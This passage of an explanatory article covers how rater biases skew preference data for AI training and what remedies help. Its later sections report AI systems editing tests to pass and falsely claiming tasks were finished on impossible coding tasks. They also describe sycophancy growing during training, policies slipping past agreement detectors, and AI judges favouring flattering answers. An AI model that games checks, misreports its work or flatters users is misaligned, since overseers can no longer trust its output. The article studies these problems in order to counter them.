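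A search can't find a preference about something that doesn't vary across the responses. PRISM's responses came from many models and often differed in whether they engaged with the question at all. Community Alignment's responses differed more in content, because they came from one model that had been told to express diverse values. A developer can inspect these differences before paying for any ratings. Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, because embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness. Their results therefore can't show whether raters fall for confident mistakes, so the gold labels in step 2 are needed to test for that.

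Testing many features produces false alarms. If 32 independent features have no real effect, the chance that at least one appears significant at the 5 percent level is about 81 percent. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, would require a p-value below 0.0016 for each feature. Alternatively, researchers can search half of the data for candidate features and test only the best ones on the other half.

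Even a feature that survives testing may not be what raters responded to. That matters if the developer wants to change the raters' behaviour, but it matters less for predicting the effects of training, since a reward model can learn any pattern that predicts the choices. Verhoeven and colleagues found that reward models relied more on simple cues such as length for pairs they hadn't trained on than for pairs they had. The models predicted people's choices well when people preferred the longer response, but had to memorise many of the cases where people preferred the shorter one.

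### Step 6: Compare groups of raters

If a lean is larger in one group of raters than in another, the difference may point to a cause. MultiPref is a dataset in which two experts, two non-experts and an AI model judged each of about 10,000 pairs. Because everyone judged the same pairs, differences between the groups can't come from the prompts or the responses. Findeis and colleagues measured how strongly each group's choices favoured verbosity:

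| Judge | Strength for verbosity |
|---|---|
| Experts (two sets) | 0.30 and 0.32 |
| Non-experts (two sets) | 0.37 and 0.37 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.38 |

The two sets from each human group are close enough that the gap between experts and non-experts is probably real. If the experts gave length the right weight, the non-experts favoured the wordier response by about 6 points too much. If the experts also gave length too much weight, the non-experts' skew is larger. The AI judge was further from the experts than the non-experts were, so replacing human raters with it would not have reduced the skew.

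Differences between individuals can be much larger. Movva and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each Community Alignment annotator who had judged enough pairs. Most preferred lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18 percent preferred paragraphs. Averaging all their choices gives a clear lean toward lists and hides this minority.

Groups defined by one trait often differ in others too. The reward models in Verhoeven and colleagues' study did especially badly on unseen choices by Community Alignment annotators with no more than a secondary education. Almost all of these annotators had joined in a second recruitment wave, so the result doesn't establish that they had different tastes. The researchers found no difference in their English or in the topics they discussed. The cause could be education or something about the second wave, and the data aren't enough to tell which.

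Random assignment avoids this problem for pay, time limits and prompt authorship, as long as writers and strangers judge the same pairs. The developer has to plan the random assignment while collecting the data. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, preference datasets often include timestamps but don't reliably include rater IDs, and they usually leave out workload, breaks and what the rater had read earlier. Without rater IDs, a developer can't calculate the effective sample size.

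### Telling a bias from a preference

Even if the audit confirms that raters choose the longer of two equally accurate answers 55 percent of the time, they might simply like longer answers, and the choices alone can't rule that out. This objection applies to every step that uses only the recorded choices.

This also applies to how *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* measures error. The paper compares each reward model with the human majority, so a model that favors lists as much as people do counts as well calibrated. That comparison is a sensible test of a reward model, but it can't detect a skew that most raters share.

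Gold labels answer the objection for facts. A rater who chooses a false answer because it is longer has made a mistake, whatever the rater's taste in length. For matters of style, some designs can separate the two explanations partly, because they predict different results:

| Change | If the lean is a bias | If the lean is a preference |
|---|---|---|
| Give raters more time or a fact check | It shrinks | It stays |
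| Remove what usually comes with the feature | It stays, though nothing useful remains | It may vanish, because they wanted the content |
| Use prompts where the feature is relevant | It stays the same | It changes with the user's needs |
| Show raters their own pattern and ask them to reconsider | They want to change their choices | They stand by them |

The second row helps explain an apparent conflict in the evidence on length. Wordier responses won more often than they lost in the Arena and MultiPref data, but people chose the padded version only 33.7 percent of the time in the controlled pairs. The simplest explanation is that people often choose long answers for their content. This is still a conjecture, because the prompts and raters differed. A developer could test it by taking pairs in which the longer answer won, padding the shorter one to the same length, and asking new raters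 to choose.

The third row would show whether irrelevance explains the sustainability case. If raters still marked down eco-friendly advice when the user had asked how to cut emissions, irrelevance couldn't be the reason.

None of these tests is decisive. A rater given more time may read a long answer properly and like it more, so a preference for long answers that grows with time isn't necessarily a bias. Raters who see the pattern in their own choices may defend it out of pride, or disown it because they think the researcher disapproves. Taste and error can also occur together, since a rater who likes thorough answers may mistake a padded answer for a thorough one and choose it.

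Even if the raters' preference passes all four tests, the model's users may not share it. The developer can check by showing the same matched pairs to a random sample of users, ideally after they have tried to use the answers. If users also choose the longer answer 55 percent of the time, the raters have represented them well. If users choose it 45 percent of the time, the raters' preference is a skew for this product, even though it is sincere.

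## Reducing the skew without losing the accuracy

If raters choose longer responses too often, a developer can remove the skew by reversing some of those choices, but this can make the data less accurate. In the example with 400 gold-labelled pairs, raters chose the longer response 230 times, although it was better only 200 times. Reversing 30 of those 230 choices at random would bring the signed error to about zero. But 76 percent of the 230 choices were right, so the developer would correct about 7 labels and make about 23 correct ones wrong, and accuracy would fall from 80 to 76 percent. If the developer instead used the gold labels to pick 30 wrong choices from the 230 and reversed those, the signed error would also fall to zero, and accuracy would rise to 87.5 percent.

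Other remedies have the same difficulty, because raters' choices mix skew, noise and information. Developers can change how raters work, combine their judgments differently, repair the data or the reward, or replace the raters.

### Paying raters for accuracy

Modest rewards more than halved the optimism of the small-business owners in Bloom and colleagues' trials, but a small bonus had no effect on the raters in Beck and colleagues' experiment. A bonus can prevent only those errors that raters could avoid by trying harder. Its effect on skew also depends on which gold-labelled questions are used to award it.

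Take the sharper, skewed rater from the earlier example, who is right on 88 percent of pairs when the longer response is better and 73 percent when it is worse. An equally sharp rater with no length bias is right on 82 percent of both. These are their scores on different sets of gold questions:

| Gold pairs where the longer response is better | Skewed rater | Unbiased rater |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85% | 82% |
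| 50% | 81% | 82% |
| 20% | 76% | 82% |

With the first set, the bonus would reward the skew. To discourage it, a developer needs many gold pairs in which the longer response is worse, but raters who notice the pattern may start choosing short responses without reading them.

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) offered 90 annotators a bonus worth half their base pay for answering hidden check questions correctly. Those who passed were also more accurate on other questions, so check questions can identify good raters. This comparison doesn't show that the bonus improved anyone's work, because everyone was offered it.

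Checking raters against experts is expensive. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose checking whether raters agree with their own earlier judgments instead, and show that this is sometimes a more efficient way to assess them. But paying raters for self-consistency is a poor way to reduce skew, because a rater who very strongly prefers longer answers can be more consistent than an unbiased rater despite being less accurate.

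### Independent judgments

Some raters may favour an answer because it agrees with what they already believe. Shapira and colleagues give this as a reason for the untested conjecture that people are more biased when they judge answers to their own prompts. If they are right, having strangers judge the answers would help more with rare misconceptions than with common ones.

Suppose people who hold a misconception, including the prompt's writer, choose the response that endorses it 80 percent of the time, and everyone else does so 20 percent of the time. Independent raters will choose that response 38 percent of the time if 30 percent of them share the misconception, but 62 percent of the time if 70 percent share it. Independent judging won't help if raters endorse false beliefs out of politeness.

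A developer could keep some of what only the writer knows by asking writers to explain what they want before they see any responses, then showing that explanation to the strangers.

Raters may also need to be independent of the AI. In *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), 106 freelancers answered questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. They gave an initial probability for each answer, saw GPT-4's answer, and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received research suggestions from GPT-4.

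After the research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose less in those cases. Some explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI. Participants with the suggestions were right 73 percent of the time, those without them 74 percent, and GPT-4 75 percent, so on average people would have done about as well by always agreeing with it.

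Recording a first impression didn't protect these participants. Raters could instead finish their research before seeing the AI's answer, but the experiment didn't test this. Raters also can't do this when they have to judge the AI's answer itself, although a developer could still hide an AI judge's verdict from them.

### Splitting a judgment into parts

In Brüggen and colleagues' study, splitting forecasts reduced upward bias except where managers were competing for scarce ingredients. Splitting evaluations might similarly help when raters let one quality of a response affect their judgment of another. For example, crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study missed more factual errors in assertive responses. A developer could ask one group to check a plain list of the response's claims and another to judge the tone of the full text, then decide how much each part should count.

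*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) points out that splitting a task helps only if people can judge the parts more easily than the whole. Errors in the parts may also be related. In the paper's example, ten research papers all seem to show that an AI system is safe but depend on the same doubtful assumption. Similarly, a rater who likes long answers might give them higher scores for accuracy, clarity and usefulness, and adding the three scores would not remove the effect of that preference.

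Separate scores can also miss problems that a rater would notice when reading the whole response, such as accurate claims that together give a misleading impression.

### More judges reduce noise, up to a point

De Silva and Thesmar estimated how noise in the analysts' median forecast varies with the number of analysts. For three-year forecasts, noise was 6.5 percent of average squared earnings with one analyst, and they estimate that it would be 3.2 percent with infinitely many. For one-year forecasts, the figures were 1.8 and 0.4 percent. The relationship was close to

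noise with N analysts = floor + (noise with one analyst − floor) / N.

By this formula, ten analysts reduce the noise in three-year forecasts to about 3.5 percent, and the next 90 reduce it by only 0.3 percentage points more.

The floor exists because analysts share some of their noise. If the noise is equally correlated between every pair of analysts, that correlation equals the floor divided by the noise with one analyst. It is 0.49 at three years and 0.22 at one year. An unlimited number of three-year forecasters would then reduce noise only about as much as two independent ones. These estimates come from comparing companies followed by few analysts with companies followed by many. Such companies differ in other ways, so adding analysts to a particular company might have a different effect.

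Adding analysts doesn't remove a bias they share. Using the same machine-learning method, de Silva and Thesmar estimated bias at 11.5 percent for three-year forecasts. If that bias stayed the same however many analysts there were, going from one analyst to infinitely many would reduce bias and noise combined from 18.0 to 14.7 percent, a fall of less than a fifth.

### Combining people with a statistical model

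A statistical model can learn how far to trust people and in which direction they tend to err. De Silva and Thesmar trained models on the public data plus the analysts' median forecast. These are the errors of the most accurate version at each horizon:

| Forecast horizon | Analysts alone | Machine alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 11.0% | 15.6% | 9.7% |
| Two years | 36.7% | 26.2% | 24.2% |
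| Three years | 42.4% | 25.1% | 24.3% |

The reported improvement over analysts from combining them with the machine was about 10 percent at one year and 33 percent at longer horizons. At three years, the combination was only 3 percent more accurate than the machine alone. Most of the improvement came from relying less on the analysts, who still added a little useful information.

In the surveyor example, the insurer first subtracts the surveyor's average bias of 4, which reduces the MSE from 52 to 36. The gap between the corrected estimate and the benchmark has a variance of 96, of which 80 comes from the surveyor's information and 16 from noise. The best combined estimate therefore lies 80/96, or five-sixths, of the way from the benchmark to the corrected estimate. This removes 4.9 of the error from noise but adds 2.2 by discarding some of the surveyor's information, so the MSE falls to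 33.3.

To do the same with raters, a developer could train a model to predict gold labels from the raters' choices, an AI judge's score and features such as length. The gold labels are essential because a model trained to predict the raters' choices instead will learn to reproduce their skew.

### Repairing the training data

A developer can also correct the choices that show a particular skew. Movva and colleagues did this with Chatbot Arena votes, which favoured unsafe answers over refusals. They reversed up to 1,000 of the choices, taking the pairs with the highest values of the refusal feature, and trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, rose from 8.9 to 46.2 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Accuracy on the test's other subjects, including mathematics and following instructions, didn't change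 significantly.

The gain of 37 percentage points is large for so few changes, but the repaired model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong. The researchers also didn't train a policy on the repaired model. The method works best if the feature reliably identifies bad choices. If some of the 1,000 refusals were unnecessary, reversing those votes would have taught the model to prefer unhelpful answers.

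Reversing the votes also changed the leaderboard. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 rating points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. An uncorrected skew can therefore affect both which model a developer thinks is best and how the developer trains the next one.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* added new training pairs instead of changing old ones. The researchers found pairs in which neither response had a suspect feature, such as jargon, and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response. They kept the original choice as the winner. After training on these pairs, the reward models' rate of preferring the feature differed from people's by 10.0 percentage points on average, down from 20.5. Their average score on a general test barely changed.

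The models disagreed with the human majority less often about vagueness, jargon and length, but more often about two other features:

| Feature | Disagreement before | Disagreement after |
|---|---|---|
| Structure, such as lists | 12.6% | 17.3% |
| Sycophancy | 40.6% | 44.4% |

The models' preference for structure was already about as strong as people's, and their preference for sycophancy was slightly weaker. Training on the new pairs reduced these preferences too much, because each feature appeared only in losing responses. To teach a model that a feature is irrelevant, a developer could add it equally often to winning and losing responses.

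Developers can also keep evaluators' choices but interpret them differently. *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* proposes doing this by modelling what evaluators believe about an AI's behaviour. Suppose an evaluator prefers a broken program because the AI says it works. If the developer knows that the evaluator believed the AI, the choice is evidence that the evaluator wants working programs rather than false assurances. The method needs a good enough model of evaluators' beliefs, and even then their choices may fit more than one explanation.

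### The smallest penalty that stops amplification

If the skew remains in the reward model, a developer can still try to stop policy training from amplifying it. Shapira and colleagues do this by subtracting a penalty, λ, from the reward of any response that agrees with a user's false belief. Let m₁ be the average of e^βr over the original model's agreeing responses, and m₀ the same average over its corrections. Their Theorem 6 gives the smallest sufficient penalty for each prompt:

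λ = max(0, (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀)).

In the earlier example, raters' 53 percent preference for warmth became 77 percent after training with β at 10. If the favoured responses agree with a false belief, m₁ is 3.32 and m₀ is 1, so λ is 0.12. The penalty cancels the extra reward, so the policy stays at 50 percent.

Of the policies that don't increase agreement, this one is the closest to the ordinary trained policy in KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It preserves that policy's relative probabilities among agreeing responses and among corrections, so training can still improve both kinds. But it only stops agreement from increasing, so a model that endorsed false beliefs half the time before training will still do so afterwards.

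The penalty λ also depends on the optimisation pressure β. In the earlier example with a few excellent corrections, λ is 0.83 when β is 1 and 0.19 when β is 2. It is zero when β is 3, because the corrections then win without a penalty. A developer who changes the optimisation pressure has to recalculate the penalty.

The biggest practical difficulty is detecting agreement. Suppose half of the original model's responses agree with the user, and a detector misses a fifth of those because they endorse the belief only by implication. With β at 10 and the same reward gap, training with the penalty gives:

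| Response | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement that the detector recognises | 40% | 40% |
| Agreement that the detector misses | 10% | 24% |
| Correction | 50% | 36% |

The detector shows no increase in agreement, but agreement has risen from 50 to 64 percent. This is better than 77 percent, but the remaining agreement is harder to spot. Shapira and colleagues warn that optimising against a detector risks exploiting its errors in this way.

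The developer also must know which prompts contain a false belief. If the penalty applies to true beliefs too, it discourages the model from agreeing with users who are right. Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty, so how much it would help in practice is unknown. They cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a simpler version, with one penalty for all prompts, reduced sycophancy in best-of-N selection.

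### AI judges and checkable outcomes

Shapira and colleagues suggest that feedback from AI systems or explicit rules could avoid annotators' biases, but AI judges have biases too. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on pairs of responses to opinionated questions, such as whether modern art is lazy. The AI judges chose the more sycophantic response about 75 to 85 percent of the time, while people chose it about half the time. Replacing the people with these judges would have introduced a large skew toward sycophancy.

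Newer models may behave differently, so a developer has to test the judge it plans to use. An AI judge can still help reduce noise or check facts that raters don't have time to check. Its low cost makes its skew more dangerous in one respect, because a developer can afford to apply the same judge to millions of pairs.

Checkable outcomes, such as whether a program passes its tests, don't depend on anyone's opinion. They work well when the check covers everything that matters, but otherwise training favours responses that pass the check for the wrong reasons. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) note in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that AI systems often learn to edit the tests when a training environment is even slightly misconfigured.

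This is still a problem for recent models. Bowkis and colleagues cite company reports that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said in 29 percent of samples that it had finished. Because the tasks were designed to have no honest solution, these figures don't represent ordinary use, but they show why a developer should also check how a model passed a test.

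### Debate with judges who are sometimes wrong

Many questions have no gold label or reliable test. Debate between two AI systems may still help with these, because the systems can try to narrow their disagreement to something a person can judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debates about scientific and technological discoveries raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. That still leaves many errors, and debaters could learn to exploit any that the judges share.

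Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute have proposed a way to allow for such errors. They assume that people are wrong on at most a small fraction, ε, of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. In a debate, Alice argues that a claim is true and Bob argues that it is false. Bob may choose up to a fraction ε of the questions and change the human answers to them however he likes.

If ε is 1 percent and there are 10,000 possible questions, Bob can change 100 answers. He can defeat an argument that needs 60 particular answers to all be "yes" by changing one of them. But if Alice needs a majority of 1,000 answers and 700 are "yes", Bob can only reduce that to 600, and she still wins. With ideal debaters, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives any set of errors of this size.

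This protects against skew as well as noise, because Bob can make all the changes in the same direction. But it doesn't help if the errors are common. Wen and colleagues' evaluators misjudged more than 40 percent of answers about long passages, so debaters would have to reduce such disagreements to much easier questions.

Bob can't list every question in the set, so the researchers suggest saving a copy of Bob at the start. The judge asks the copy whether to reject each human answer, and restores it to its saved state after every question so that it can't adapt. Sampling other questions checks that the copy doesn't reject too many answers. The copy would need to have worked out much of Bob's strategy in advance, which could be very hard.

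One objection is that nobody can measure ε for questions without known answers. The researchers reply that teams with more time and expertise could sometimes provide better answers to compare with. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until debates stopped being useful, then lower it a little. The researchers admit that this is not ideal, since it sets ε by what is practical rather than safe. People's actual error rate could be higher than the ε chosen this way.

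The researchers point out that the human error rate depends on which questions are counted. People might be wrong on 1 percent of the questions they normally encounter, but debaters might learn to ask mostly about that 1 percent. Developers can see which questions trained debaters ask, but they would still have to assume an error rate for those questions.

Another objection is that Bob could use the whole allowance on one topic. If 0.1 percent of all questions concern a particular drug and ε is 1 percent, Bob can change every answer about it, and Alice may be unable to prove anything about the drug. Applying the limit separately to each topic would prevent this, but it requires the stronger assumption that people are reliable on every topic.

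### Arguments that don't depend on a few answers

Li, Xun and colleagues propose a debate in which Bob can win by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors. In their example, Alice says most of the correct published papers on a subject support her claim. If she says 50 of 99 papers support it, one mistake could remove that majority, so Bob can object.

If she says that two-thirds of the papers support it, Bob can check one of those papers at random. For her overall claim to be false, she must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers, so Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of finding one of them. If each paper's status depends on further claims of the same kind, the chance falls to 1 in 64 after three levels. About 290 repetitions, each requiring one human judgment, would then give a 99 percent chance of catching a false claim. Checking every claim at the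 third level would take about 970,000 judgments.

This saves a lot of work, but it doesn't correct the judges. If they share a bias that makes them accept the papers Alice has misdescribed, Bob's sampling won't expose her. Li, Xun and colleagues also prove that no method can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box, using only the answers people give. Knowing where people tend to err could therefore make better methods possible.

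*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) shows that one AI system without an opponent can prove some results to a checker, if those results would hold even if a small fraction of the human answers were wrong. The paper suggests achieving this robustness by rephrasing questions or taking the majority answer from several people. Rephrasing may help if the wording causes the error, but a majority vote won't help if most people make the same mistake.

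*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) makes the dependence on human reliability explicit. Its guarantees require knowing, for each use, how often a check passes a false claim and how often a person carries out the check incorrectly. Both rates have to be measured because they can't be derived from theory.

### Errors that survive checking

A measured error rate can become outdated as training changes what the model produces. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training AI systems for human approval concentrates the remaining errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Their argument is about AI systems that do safety research, but it applies to ordinary raters too.

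Suppose reviewers catch 90 percent of obvious errors and 20 percent of subtle ones. Training removes most of the obvious errors because reviewers penalise them, but leaves the subtle ones:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 90 | 10 |
| Subtle errors | 10 | 10 |
| Errors that reviewers catch | 83 | 11 |
| Errors that reviewers miss | 17 | 9 |

The model has improved, and fewer errors get past the reviewers. But with no change in their skill, the share of errors they miss has risen from 17 to 45 percent. A developer who relied on the earlier figure would be too confident in the reviewers. Training could also increase the number of subtle errors, though this example doesn't assume that it does.

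Wen and colleagues' experiment fits the argument, since evaluators accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained, though flaws in the training set-up limit how far the result applies. A developer needs new gold labels for the trained model's responses to find out whether this is happening, because the old labels only show how well people judged the model before training.

### Choosing a remedy

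The right remedy depends on the cause of the skew and on whether reliable answers are available.

| Remedy | Error it treats | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus for matching gold labels | Skew and noise due to low effort | A badly chosen set of gold questions can reward the skew |
| Strangers judge the responses | Skew toward the prompt writer's own beliefs | Loses some of what the writer meant |
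| Separate judgments of each quality | Skew that carries over from one quality to another | More work, and the parts may share a bias |
| More raters | Noise, down to a floor | More pay, with no effect on shared skew |
| Combining raters with a model | Skew and noise | Needs gold labels and loses some private information |
| Relabelling known bad choices | A specific skew in the data | Can reverse choices that were right |
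| Added pairs that penalise a feature | A reward model's excessive taste for that feature | Can overcorrect |
| Agreement penalty | Amplification of sycophancy in policy training | Needs a reliable detector and leaves existing sycophancy in place |
| AI judges | Noise, and errors from lack of time | Can introduce a larger skew than the raters had |
| Checkable outcomes | Skew and noise in whatever the check covers | Rewards cheating and neglects whatever the check misses |
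| Debate with an ε allowance | Rare errors, including ones in the same direction | Nobody can confirm ε for many questions, and some true claims become impossible to prove |
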